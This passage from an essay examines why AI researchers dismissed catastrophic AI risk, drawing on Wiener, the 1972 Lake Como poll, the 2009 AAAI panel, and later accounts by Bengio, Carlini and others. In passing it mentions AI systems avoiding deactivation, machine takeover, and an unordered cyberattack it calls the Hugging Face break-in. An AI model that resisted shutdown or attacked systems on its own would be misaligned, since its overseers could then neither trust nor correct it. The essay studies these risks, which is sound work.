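| Hype backlash: memory of AI winters | Researchers whose careers a winter damaged, and their students | Rarely before the mid-1970s; complaints of exaggerated capability | A long run of technical success | Long timelines: success also shortens forecasts |
| Hype backlash: reaction to current hype | Researchers of any age in heavily publicised subfields | More when publicity grows | Better and more recent measurements of what systems can do | Empirical culture: new results also persuade |
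| Science fiction: resemblance to films | Researchers who picture film robots when they hear the claim | References to films, malice and metal bodies | Scenarios that resemble no film | Absurdity heuristic: both predict ridicule |
| Science fiction: outside messengers | Researchers who judge claims by credentials | After warnings from public figures | The same claim from a respected insider | Career standing: an insider also makes worry safer |
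| Incentives: money | People whose income depends on fast development | More when regulation looks likely; utopian promises welcome | Leaving the industry; funding for safety work | Self-image: both predict dismissal among builders of AI |
| Incentives: career standing | Junior researchers without secure posts | More in public than in anonymous answers | Anonymity; eminent colleagues who speak up | Outside messengers: both predict that insiders matter |
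| Incentives: self-image | People with a life's work in AI, even after retirement | Equally in public and in private | Warnings that cast researchers as the solution | Money: both predict dismissal among builders of AI |
| Empirical culture | Experimentalists more than theorists | Requests for evidence; utopian promises also rejected | Demonstrations in real systems | Long timelines: demonstrations may also shorten forecasts |
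| Absurdity heuristic | Anyone, inside the field or outside it | Before engaging with the argument; utopian promises also rejected | Repetition, even without new evidence | Unfamiliarity: both predict that dismissers cannot state the argument |
| Unfamiliarity | Researchers who have never met the argument | Before the arguments reached the field | A clear explanation alone | Absurdity heuristic: both predict that dismissers cannot state the argument |
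| Long timelines | Researchers with the most distant forecasts | References to dates and missing capabilities | Shorter forecasts | Hype backlash: both predict a change after technical success |

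## What the documents show: AI winters, early warnings and the 2009 panel

According to the hype-backlash explanation, the AI winters taught researchers to scorn talk of superhuman machines. If so, researchers who heard warnings before the mid-1970s should have taken them more seriously than later researchers did. This can be checked against papers, letters and an opinion poll from before the first winter, which were not shaped by hindsight.

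### The winters and the name of the field

Grba observed in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that AI researchers made strong claims and bold predictions from the field's early days. Some of their promises had failed well before the first AI winter. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who ran the machine-intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, called language interpretation the "graveyard" of many well-financed machine-translation projects. He was still hopeful, and thought complete working models of an artificial intelligence, "at the most primitive level", were not very far off.

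In 1972, the applied mathematician James Lighthill submitted a government-backed assessment of British AI research, which was published the following year. According to *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history drawn from conference archives, Lighthill wanted money moved from building robots to biomedical and industrial uses. He was especially critical of Michie's work, and Michie's funding suffered. A second contraction followed in the late 1980s, when expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) disappointed the companies that had bought them.

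The journalist John Markoff wrote in The New York Times in 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. He was summarising events years later, and he was describing what people called their work, not what they believed about its risks. A researcher could drop the term to protect a grant and still think superhuman machines possible, or even dangerous. There were also reasons to dislike the term that had nothing to do with reputation. Michie found it unhappy in 1973 because it drew attention to artefacts, when the aim was a theory of intelligence wherever it occurs. He compared the field to aerodynamics, which most people associate with aeroplanes rather than birds, and he preferred the term "machine intelligence".

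Researchers avoided the name "artificial intelligence", which is some evidence that the winters made them careful about how they sounded. It doesn't show how they would have responded to a warning of danger before the winters.

### Warnings before the first winter

When Turing argued in 1950 that machines might think, most scientists doubted that anyone could build such machines. I. J. Good (1962), a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, recalled a cliché that people repeated at computing symposia, that a computer never goes beyond its program unless it breaks down. He allowed that the cliché was useful for explaining the computers of the day. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote Turing's admission that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. AI did not become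 a named field until 1956, so this episode can't be evidence of how AI researchers treated warnings about AI.

Norbert Wiener's warning is a better test. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in May 1960. He imagined a machine that plans wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. One reader on the forum LessWrong noted in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* that such passages overlap strongly with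 later discussion of AI risk.

Arthur Samuel, an AI researcher at IBM who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in Science four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it except what people put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

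Samuel was defending the symposium cliché on philosophical grounds, but his argument misses Wiener's point. Wiener's war machine needs no will of its own to cause harm, because it does exactly what its programmers specified and they specified the wrong thing. Samuel's own work had also cast doubt on the cliché. Michie later wrote that the checkers program had learned to play far better than its author, which helped to discredit the cruder forms of the idea that "you only get out what you put in".

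Even so, Samuel gave his reasons in print, where Wiener or anyone else could answer them. He was less patient two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an older paper of Wiener's as level-headed, contrasted it with the 1960 warning, and wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation". The hype-backlash explanation would predict a harsher tone after a winter, but one man's choice of words is weak evidence for it, and Samuel had already rejected Wiener's argument when the field was young and confident.

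The comparison with fiction is just as old. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about Wiener with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", although his war machine is not evil. U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, who died in 1964, opened with the question of whether humanlike computers were "just science fiction". Wiener answered that machines getting the upper hand was definitely a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and he blamed intellectual laziness. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (Fortune, 1964) began with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Journalists chose these comparisons, so the articles do not prove that researchers dismissed the risk because of them, only that researchers could have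 learned the association before any AI winter.

In 1965 Good published a warning of his own. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He said almost nothing more about that condition. Some AI researchers read the paper because Michie chose it as background for a meeting he was planning.

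### Lake Como and the poll of 1972

The meeting took place in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, before the Lighthill report appeared. Ten men attended, nearly all from AI research or connected industries. They included John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop where the field got its name. Powell found in the archives that they thought the dangers worth discussing. Their list included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", help for political megalomaniacs, and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. They also proposed remedies, such as state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. In his Nature article, Michie described the worry that city dwellers would come to depend on automated systems that nobody fully understood or controlled any longer.

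The group's members then signed a conclusion that acknowledged important social consequences but committed them to no further work, on the grounds that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". Ng gave much the same answer 43 years later, when he compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Powell considers this answer disingenuous, because the group speculated freely when it favoured AI. McCarthy, for instance, planned to tell the meeting that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better. Powell also suggests a financial motive. In April 1971 Michie described the conference entirely in terms of threats to humanity and wanted the word "responsibility" in its title. By the time it met, the title referred to "social implications" and the agenda included benefits. Lighthill had begun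 to threaten Michie's funding during the same period. This evidence is independent, but it shows only that the funding threat and the change in framing coincided. Powell concludes only that Lighthill might have influenced Michie's priorities, and leaves open how money and technological optimism combined in each participant's thinking.

Michie's later actions fit the incentive explanation poorly. He had more reason than anyone else at Lake Como to fear for his funding, yet he alone kept pursuing the subject. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to arrange further conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker and the only member of the group from outside computing, warned him that the others showed little support for the study. The hype-backlash explanation also predicts that researchers whose careers were damaged by an AI winter would be the most dismissive,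 and Michie is a clear exception. His colleagues lost interest without such damage to explain it, and several of them were in America, unaffected by Lighthill's report.

Ten invited guests can't represent a field, but Michie also published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

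This result suggests that some researchers took the danger seriously but the field as a whole did not. It is hard to interpret, because a takeover of human affairs might stop well short of extinction, and "substantial" could mean 5 per cent to one person and 50 to another. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that the article gives few details of the method and leaves unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell partly answers this by reporting that he had used the same questionnaire at Lake Como. Nothing shows how the 67 respondents were chosen, and people willing to fill in a form about machine takeover may have taken the idea more seriously than their colleagues did.

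The same respondents also estimated how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence, and split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Many of them therefore saw a real risk in something they expected to be half a century away. This counts against the simplest form of the long-timelines account, in which researchers dismiss a risk just because they think it is distant. A stricter test would be whether the people who gave late dates were the ones who answered "negligible", but Michie printed only totals.

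Their dates also cast some doubt on the usual picture of a reckless field before the first winter. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* observes that the median respondent did not expect human-level AI much sooner than later experts did, counting in years from when each group was asked. The form seems to have offered only about five options, so some people who meant 35 years may have ticked 50. Even so, the poll suggests that the famous promises came from a confident minority.

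The dismissal began before the AI winters. Before Lighthill's report came out, Samuel had told Wiener that machines have no will, McCarthy had said it was too early, and about half of a sample of researchers in the field had called the risk negligible. The other half had not, so the winters may still have turned a divided field into a dismissive one.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question officially. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. AAAI lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Margaret Boden, a historian and philosopher of the field; Ng; and Etzioni, who later polled his colleagues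 about superintelligence. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. Six of them presented the findings that July in a session at the field's international conference, IJCAI (2009), in Pasadena.

The panel's instructions were to review the potential for loss of human control, and they cited Good on the intelligence explosion and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge on the singularity, the moment when machines surpass people and change becomes too fast to follow. Its members must therefore have known something of the arguments, though they may have considered only some of them. Burden and colleagues credit Steve Omohundro with an early version of the power-seeking argument, which he published in 2008. *AAAI Presidential Panel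 on Long-Term AI Futures*, the account of the panel's work that Horvitz and Selman issued in August 2009, does not include it. The loss-of-control scenarios it mentions come from popular novels and films.

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They gave very little argument for it. Their closest thing to an argument was a contrast with the biologists of 1975, who had faced a sudden new ability to alter genes. AI had made graceful and steady progress, and its own scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. That is a reason to expect human-level AI late, and it fits both the long-timelines account and the memory of broken promises, but it is not evidence about whether people could control such a machine once they had built it.

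The panel's members agreed that research into verifying how complex systems behave was valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, because technical work would help people judge how likely one was. Yet before that work had been done, the group recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists".

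Horvitz and Selman presented loss of control as a concern that lay people held and science fiction had popularised. They treated it and the technological utopia of the inventor Ray Kurzweil as two forms of the same exaggeration. Their rejection of Kurzweil's promises is some evidence against a financial motive, but the panel still expected AI to bring great benefits in medicine, transport, education and science, and a financially motivated researcher would have been content with that too. The rejection also doesn't help distinguish between hype backlash, empirical culture and the absurdity heuristic as explanations.

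Horvitz was blunter to a reporter. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. He also felt that the field had to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati". Burden and colleagues note that the astronomer Martin Rees had also likened belief in the singularity to the Rapture, in *Our Final Century*, a book about threats to humanity. The comparison was therefore not limited to AI researchers defending their field.

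Selman, the other co-chair, described the mood more plainly in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel. He recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This directly supports two of the explanations, distrust of outside messengers and the reaction against hype, and it comes from someone who had no need to embarrass his own panel. According to the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Selman added that nobody had predicted the success of neural networks and that many researchers had moved away from them. The long-timelines explanation also predicts such a change of mind after a technical surprise.

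The claim that the warnings came from outside was not quite true of his own panel. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher, chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control, which assessed the intelligence explosion and loss of control. *The Singularity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow dated 31 July 2009, describes a conversation with him. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself and set off what he called "the AI chain reaction". Fortnow does not record whether McAllester thought this dangerous. Although McAllester believed an intelligence explosion would happen, the panel's report, published a month later, mentions only overall scepticism.

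His case is a reason not to treat the panel's summary as proof that opinion had hardened since 1972. A poll records each dissenter's answer, but two chairs summarising 25 people will naturally report the prevailing view. If AAAI had asked its members to tick "negligible", "substantial" or "overwhelming", the totals might have looked much like Michie's or been far more lopsided.

Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced Stanford's AI100 project back to the 2009 panel. The AI100 panel, which found no cause for concern in 2016, was therefore continuing a discussion that the same circle had begun eight years earlier, and Etzioni sat on both panels. This makes the two verdicts weaker evidence than verdicts from two separate inquiries would have been.

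### Gaps in the record

The panel wanted to share its rationale with the public, but that rationale is hard to find. The 2009 text was an interim report that promised a final one. Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished the interim version, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in a book of essays on the singularity, and AAAI's page on the panel links to no later report. The members may have had good technical reasons that they discussed at Asilomar but never wrote up, or they may equally have had none.

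Public documents are also poor evidence of motive. A researcher who kept quiet to protect a grant would be unlikely to say so in Science, and would probably give a respectable reason such as McCarthy's. Powell could connect the Lake Como meeting with Lighthill only because Michie's letters to the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the event, survived. No comparable letters are available for the 2009 panel.

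Printed sources overrepresent people who cared enough to write, whether in alarm or in protest. Samuel's reply to Wiener is easy to find because Science published it, but a researcher who read Wiener and ignored him left no record, even though ignoring him was closer to dismissal than replying was. Later historians can also make mistakes. Boden wrote in her history of the field that McCarthy had refused to go to Lake Como because it was too soon to speculate, but the archives show that he went.

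## What researchers say about their own past views

Researchers seldom state their motives in published papers, but a few who once dismissed the risk have since explained why. Yoshua Bengio gives the fullest account. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, his fellow pioneers of deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Bengio and Hinton announced in 2023 that they had become worried about human extinction, but LeCun, who had the same training and the same evidence, did not join them.

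### Bengio's account

Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023) lists the arguments he used to believe. He thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to enjoy the benefits of AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought that dangerous machines would probably work quite differently from existing ones, so nobody could design safety mechanisms for them yet. Ng had similarly said that he didn't know how to work usefully on the problem. The other arguments depend heavily on human-level AI being distant, so they lost much of their force when it began to seem closer.

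Bengio changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He first looked for its failures, and took the ones he found as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be. The next model, GPT-4, reasoned visibly better, and he thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental besides using more computing power and longer training or better data. He had also spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90 per cent confidence. He read more about AI safety only after this, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. The long-timelines account predicts this order of events.

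But Bengio had met the argument well before his forecast changed. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019, and writes that he understood the danger intellectually without digesting what it meant for his own career. He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview recorded in autumn 2023, Lovely suggested that his old forecast had been 20 to 100 years, and Bengio agreed. He had done little more than approve of other people's safety research, although anyone who accepted Russell's argument and thought the machines might arrive in 20 years had a reason to do more.

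He attributes the gap to self-image. Most researchers want to think their work is good for the world, he wrote, and find it painful to consider that it may be greatly destructive, so human nature leads them to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told Lovely that he, like many people, "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". If self-image delayed him, a stronger motive outweighed it in 2023, when he changed his mind despite having more of a life's work to regret than ever. Turner, in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, quotes him as saying that thinking about his children's future made him act.

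The unfamiliarity explanation fits the earlier part of Bengio's career. He told Lovely that he had first come across the idea of AI causing extinction about a decade earlier, and that among machine-learning researchers "it was not a subject". He thought the risks seem "futile" to anyone who hasn't read about them. If asked five or ten years earlier whether machines smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered that researchers would build them to do what people want. Russell's book began to persuade him that this was harder than it sounds, but it didn't change the direction of his research, so a clear explanation was not enough in his case. He saw that the problem might be close only after ChatGPT was released.

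Bengio described the field's reliance on experiments as an obstacle more for his colleagues than for himself. AI researchers can easily run many controlled experiments before drawing a conclusion, but nobody has past experience with machines more capable than people. He compared how the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard understood caution in 1939. Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10 per cent chance and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher trained to think like Fermi could give AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and still consider it unscientific to dwell on it.

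Financial interest explains little in Bengio's case. TIME reported in 2023 that Bengio, unlike most of his peers, had never been enticed by industry's higher salaries or larger computers. The evidence on social pressure is thinner and more ambiguous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023) lists "taboos among AI researchers" among the subjects of its interview with him, and he told Turner that it is difficult "to go against your own church". That remark could mean that researchers fear their colleagues' disapproval, which would support the career-standing version of the incentive explanation, or that they believe in their field, which would support self-image.

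### How the account changed

Three years later, Bengio was much harder on himself. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. He had given reasons in the 2023 essay for his belief that human-level AI was far off, but in the letter he described it as something he "used to tell" himself, along with the assurance that others would find fixes in time. He was milder in his interview in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, where he said that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier and that, like most humans, he had focused on the good side of his work.

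The two accounts are compatible, since a person can have good evidence for a belief that also suits him. But the letter, unlike the essay, urged employees of the leading AI companies to leave. Admitting to motivated reasoning helps that case, because employees may recognise the same bias in themselves. In 2023 he was trying to understand why rational colleagues disagreed, and he warned that biases were probably still affecting his own judgement. The earlier account is closer to the events and less tied to a campaign, so it deserves more weight where the two differ in emphasis.

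David Krueger joined Bengio's group at the University of Montreal in 2013, and Bengio supervised his master's degree. Krueger recalls, though neither version mentions it, that when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought AI risk into the news, Bengio attributed the concerns to people reading too much science fiction. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play them down and sent the broadcast to the group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter on AI safety. Krueger objected, which led to a discussion of 66 replies, 21 from him and 11 from Bengio.

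Bengio told Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention" to Krueger's concern, but he gave it more attention than that suggests, in eleven emails and a radio appearance. He also writes in his essay that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction is incompatible with an open mind, but he doesn't mention science fiction among his own past reasons for dismissing the risk. He may be honestly misremembering. Krueger says that Bengio soon softened and came to regard the risk as a valid concern that a few people might study while others dealt with more pressing problems. Bengio held roughly that view for years, and people tend to remember the opinion they held longest.

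Krueger's first message in that discussion also makes unfamiliarity a weaker explanation for the group's attitude. It quoted a research document's statement that a system choosing actions to complete a task would naturally avoid being deactivated. The members of one of the world's leading deep-learning groups had therefore received the argument about power-seeking by email. Some may not have read it, but those who debated it over dozens of messages had at least been given its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

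### Hinton and Carlini: worry after a technical surprise

Bengio spoke out in March 2023, a few weeks before Hinton left Google to do the same. He told TIME that the two had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Their agreement is therefore more informative than if one had persuaded the other, but they had worked on the same technology for decades and were reacting to the same products.

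Bengio reports that in a talk in Cambridge that May, Hinton argued that a machine built only on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass people, because computers calculate exactly and exchange information at enormous speed. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so one model can pass on what it has learned to another far faster than a teacher can instruct a pupil. Many copies can also learn in parallel. This is a reason to expect superhuman AI soon after human-level AI, but it doesn't explain why Hinton had been unconcerned before. Krueger remembers him playing down the risk after Bostrom's book, when computers could already copy data quickly and exactly. By 2023, Hinton had presumably changed his opinion of how much the machines could learn.

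Hinton's resignation fits the prediction that people become more willing to voice concern once they leave the industry. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, criticized the timing. VentureBeat quotes her describing an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not stood by Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who took risks to challenge the companies much earlier in their careers. Her complaint was about courage over present harms, and it is little evidence of what Hinton privately believed about extinction. Bengio, who had no company to leave, voiced concern before Hinton did, which suggests that leaving a company was not necessary.

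Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, changed his mind more slowly and by less. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss GPT-2, a language model that it worried people might misuse. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) says he attended as Google's representative because he thought the model posed no serious risk and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks he was right about GPT-2, but "right for the wrong reasons". In his view, the model did no damage only because it was not capable enough to do any, and the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

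Carlini's mistake was to answer a question about future systems by examining a current one. Brooks had reasoned similarly from the limits of the Roomba. Carlini wrote his essay as the case that would have persuaded him in 2019, and its first step is that language models will become much more capable. By his own account, then, he had lacked an expectation of progress rather than an argument about what a capable system might do. That partly supports the long-timelines explanation, although he doesn't say what date he had in mind at the time. He also says the dinner was the first time he heard the idea presented seriously, about four years after Bengio's group had argued about it at length. Exposure to the arguments evidently varied a good deal across the field.

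If researchers dismissed the risk because they had the wrong expertise, people who study how systems fail should have worried first. Carlini specialises in making systems fail, yet he was not worried at first. A simple financial motive cannot account for his change of view, because his income depended on AI both before and after he became worried. He published the essay in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, another company that builds advanced AI. However, moving to an employer that talks openly about AI risk may have made the worry easier to express.

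Carlini does blame science fiction, but for other people's attitudes. He writes that because the argument for extinction sounds like dystopian fiction, many "entirely reasonable researchers" also dismiss nearer risks that sound nothing like it, such as mass surveillance or automated fraud. If he is right, the association with fiction discredits more than the extinction scenario, which is all the science-fiction explanation requires. He should not be counted as a complete convert, since he considers extinction strictly less likely than the harms he lists and expects it to come after them if it comes at all.

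### Two people who assumed the experts had an answer

Krueger was already worried when he arrived in Montreal. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons for not fearing extinction, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about the question. He concluded that most hadn't thought about it, though some, to his alarm, welcomed humanity's replacement. He had drawn the same conclusion more generally in 2023, when he called the main reasons for dismissing the risk cultural and historical.

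Krueger's evidence is a series of conversations. Early in his studies, over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger answered that it would eat the Earth, and his companions looked at him as if he were crazy. They seemed surprised that he had any view on the question. But one of them had raised it, which doesn't suggest that the group found the whole topic shameful, and they may have been reacting to how he phrased his answer. By about 2016, the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision or another speciality. When he asked directly if they were worried, they said not really, and that they mostly thought about their own research area.

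That reply fits the idea that researchers had narrowed their ambitions better than it fits fear or ridicule. People who feared for their reputations might have avoided the subject, and people who found it absurd might have laughed, but these researchers listened and went back to their specialities. Krueger found this baffling. They could have believed that the danger was decades away, as he acknowledges many in the field did. His three original possibilities didn't include researchers who briefly considered the risk and put it off for that reason.

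He also recalls how colleagues reacted to Stuart Russell, who had begun to speak publicly about the danger by 2013. Russell is a co-author of the field's standard textbook, so anyone who was only filtering out unqualified outsiders should have accepted him as qualified. In Krueger's circle, people wrote him off as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. The deep-learning researchers had apparently defined relevant expertise too narrowly to include him. This supports the outside-messenger version of the science-fiction explanation, unless they used that definition to justify a conclusion they had already reached. Krueger suspects something similar of the pioneers. Deep learning had been the underdog for years, and he thinks that asking whether its success was a bad thing would have spoiled that success for them.

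Holden Karnofsky ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and first heard about the risk in 2007. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says his most important question was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He guessed that they had strong reasons and weren't bothering to engage with the people who were worried. He thought the reason might be the distinction between a tool, which only answers questions, and an agent, which acts on its own to reach a goal. If engineers could get what they wanted from tools, nobody would need to build agents, the dangerous kind.

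He abandoned the guess after he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. He came to think that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risk. The subject combined technical and social questions, had no direct bearing on any recognisable near-term problem, and did not belong naturally to any branch of computer science. On this view, a machine-learning researcher's lack of concern was not an expert judgement, because assessing the risk was nobody's job. Ordinary division of labour could explain the lack of concern without any appeal to bias, since each specialist would assume that the risk was someone else's subject. The same reasoning weakens the testimony of the people who worried, since they had no established discipline behind them either.

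Karnofsky also described biases of his own. He used to be pessimistic about any idea that lacked "feedback loops", or chances to try something, see how it goes and adjust. He was also very suspicious of simple, logical arguments with surprising conclusions that provoke "reflexive dissent" in many people, and expected them to fail on investigation. The first habit resembles the preference for experiments that the empirical-culture explanation attributes to machine learning, and the second is close to the absurdity heuristic. Karnofsky was not a machine-learning researcher, so neither habit is unique to the field. He still had a good deal of sympathy for both, and wasn't certain that he had been right to change his mind. The people raising the concern had also put him off. Much of the early concern about AI came from the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good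 it can, and he had regarded it as a strange preoccupation of theirs. For a long time he gave very little weight to the views of some people in the movement, largely because they seemed to reach very unusual conclusions by simple logic without deep investigation. By 2016 he had warmed to the community, and he says that his changes of view influenced each other, which makes it hard to tell how much his opinion of the community affected his opinion of the risk.

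### The reasons of those who did not change

People who changed their minds have a reason to describe their old opinion as a mistake, and researchers who kept that opinion describe it differently. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and an early figure in machine learning, told VentureBeat that he was "baffled" when Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a public statement on extinction in May 2023. He said most researchers outside deep learning thought industry and the press were wildly overreacting to the apparent fluency and breadth of knowledge of language models. He considered cyberattacks the greatest danger from computers and called the warnings about extinction "extremely vague". According to Turner, Dietterich also thinks artificial general intelligence is an unscientific concept and that people should be embarrassed to use the term.

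His complaint about overreaction is what Bowman's version of the hype-backlash explanation would predict, and the word "embarrassed" suggests that he considers such talk beneath a scientist. But he also made a factual claim, that fluent text is a poor guide to ability, which has to be judged by what the systems can do. His distinction between cyberattacks and loss of control is now less clear, because the Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack that nobody had ordered.

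Dietterich himself observed that organisations that warn of extinction get their funding by convincing donors that the danger is real, and that researchers like him get theirs by convincing governments and companies that better AI will bring benefits. People in this dispute rarely apply the incentive explanation to their own side. Dietterich didn't say that funding had shaped his opinion. As an emeritus professor, he risked less by voicing concern than a junior colleague would, so his public view is probably his private one.

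Andrew Ng continued to dismiss catastrophic risk from AI, but his stated objection changed from timing to mechanism. In 2015 he said that malevolent AI might be centuries away. After Bengio and Hinton went public with their concerns, he wrote in *Existential risk? I don't get it* that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He accepted other dangers, including bias, job losses and concentration of power, and weighed them against better healthcare, safer cars and cheaper goods. He may have held both objections all along. Still, when someone keeps a conclusion after changing the argument for it, the original argument may not have been the reason they believed it.

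The evidence here for LeCun's position comes from Bengio, his opponent in this debate. According to GZERO Media, Bengio thinks that people exaggerate the scientific divide over the risk, and that he and LeCun differ about its timeframe. If that is accurate, LeCun clearly fits the long-timelines explanation. Three people are far too few to test the money explanation, though the prizewinners' jobs seem to fit it, since LeCun was working for Meta, Hinton had just left Google and Bengio had stayed at a university. Bengio and LeCun had also disagreed about technical matters that could produce different forecasts whoever employed them.

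Other critics objected to the amount of attention the risk was getting. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat that he saw room for concern but had yet to see claims or evidence he found highly credible. He pointed out that people can worry about any number of things but research funding is limited, and that repeated coverage was making people believe that only threats to civilisation matter. As proponents of the absurdity-heuristic explanation would expect, repetition makes a claim seem less absurd, but Riedl's point is that it can do so whether or not the claim is true. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, was tempted to draft a reply to the extinction statement but decided against it. He thought the statements had too many logical holes to be worth the time and found it better for his mental health to get on with his work. This is a reasonable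 choice for one person, but if most critics make it, the holes are never described in a form that anyone can check.

Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere for AI, thought the risk was getting disproportionate attention. Yet she reported that it had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine-learning conference that May, and that the few people there who discussed it said they felt marginalised. Because her report runs against her own position, it supports the career-standing explanation more strongly than the same complaint from a campaigner would, although feeling marginalised is milder than losing a job or a grant. Bengio, who was on the other side, had a roughly similar impression. He told Lovely, laughing, that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to the question had risen from something like 0.1 per cent to perhaps 5. In 2023, people on both sides thought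 the public wasn't hearing their view. Ng, for instance, cited the Stanford researcher Chris Manning's remark that the AI community has a large, quiet majority who get on with building things.

### What they admit and what they attribute to others

Sorting these accounts by explanation brings out a difference between what people say about themselves and what they say about their colleagues.

| Explanation | Reported about themselves | Reported about others |
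|---|---|---|
| Hype backlash | Dietterich, who thinks the response to language models is excessive | Dietterich, of researchers outside deep learning; Krueger, of the field after several hype cycles |
| Science fiction | Nobody | Carlini, of reasonable colleagues; Krueger, of Bengio |
| Outside messengers | Karnofsky, of some effective altruists | Krueger, of colleagues who discounted Russell |
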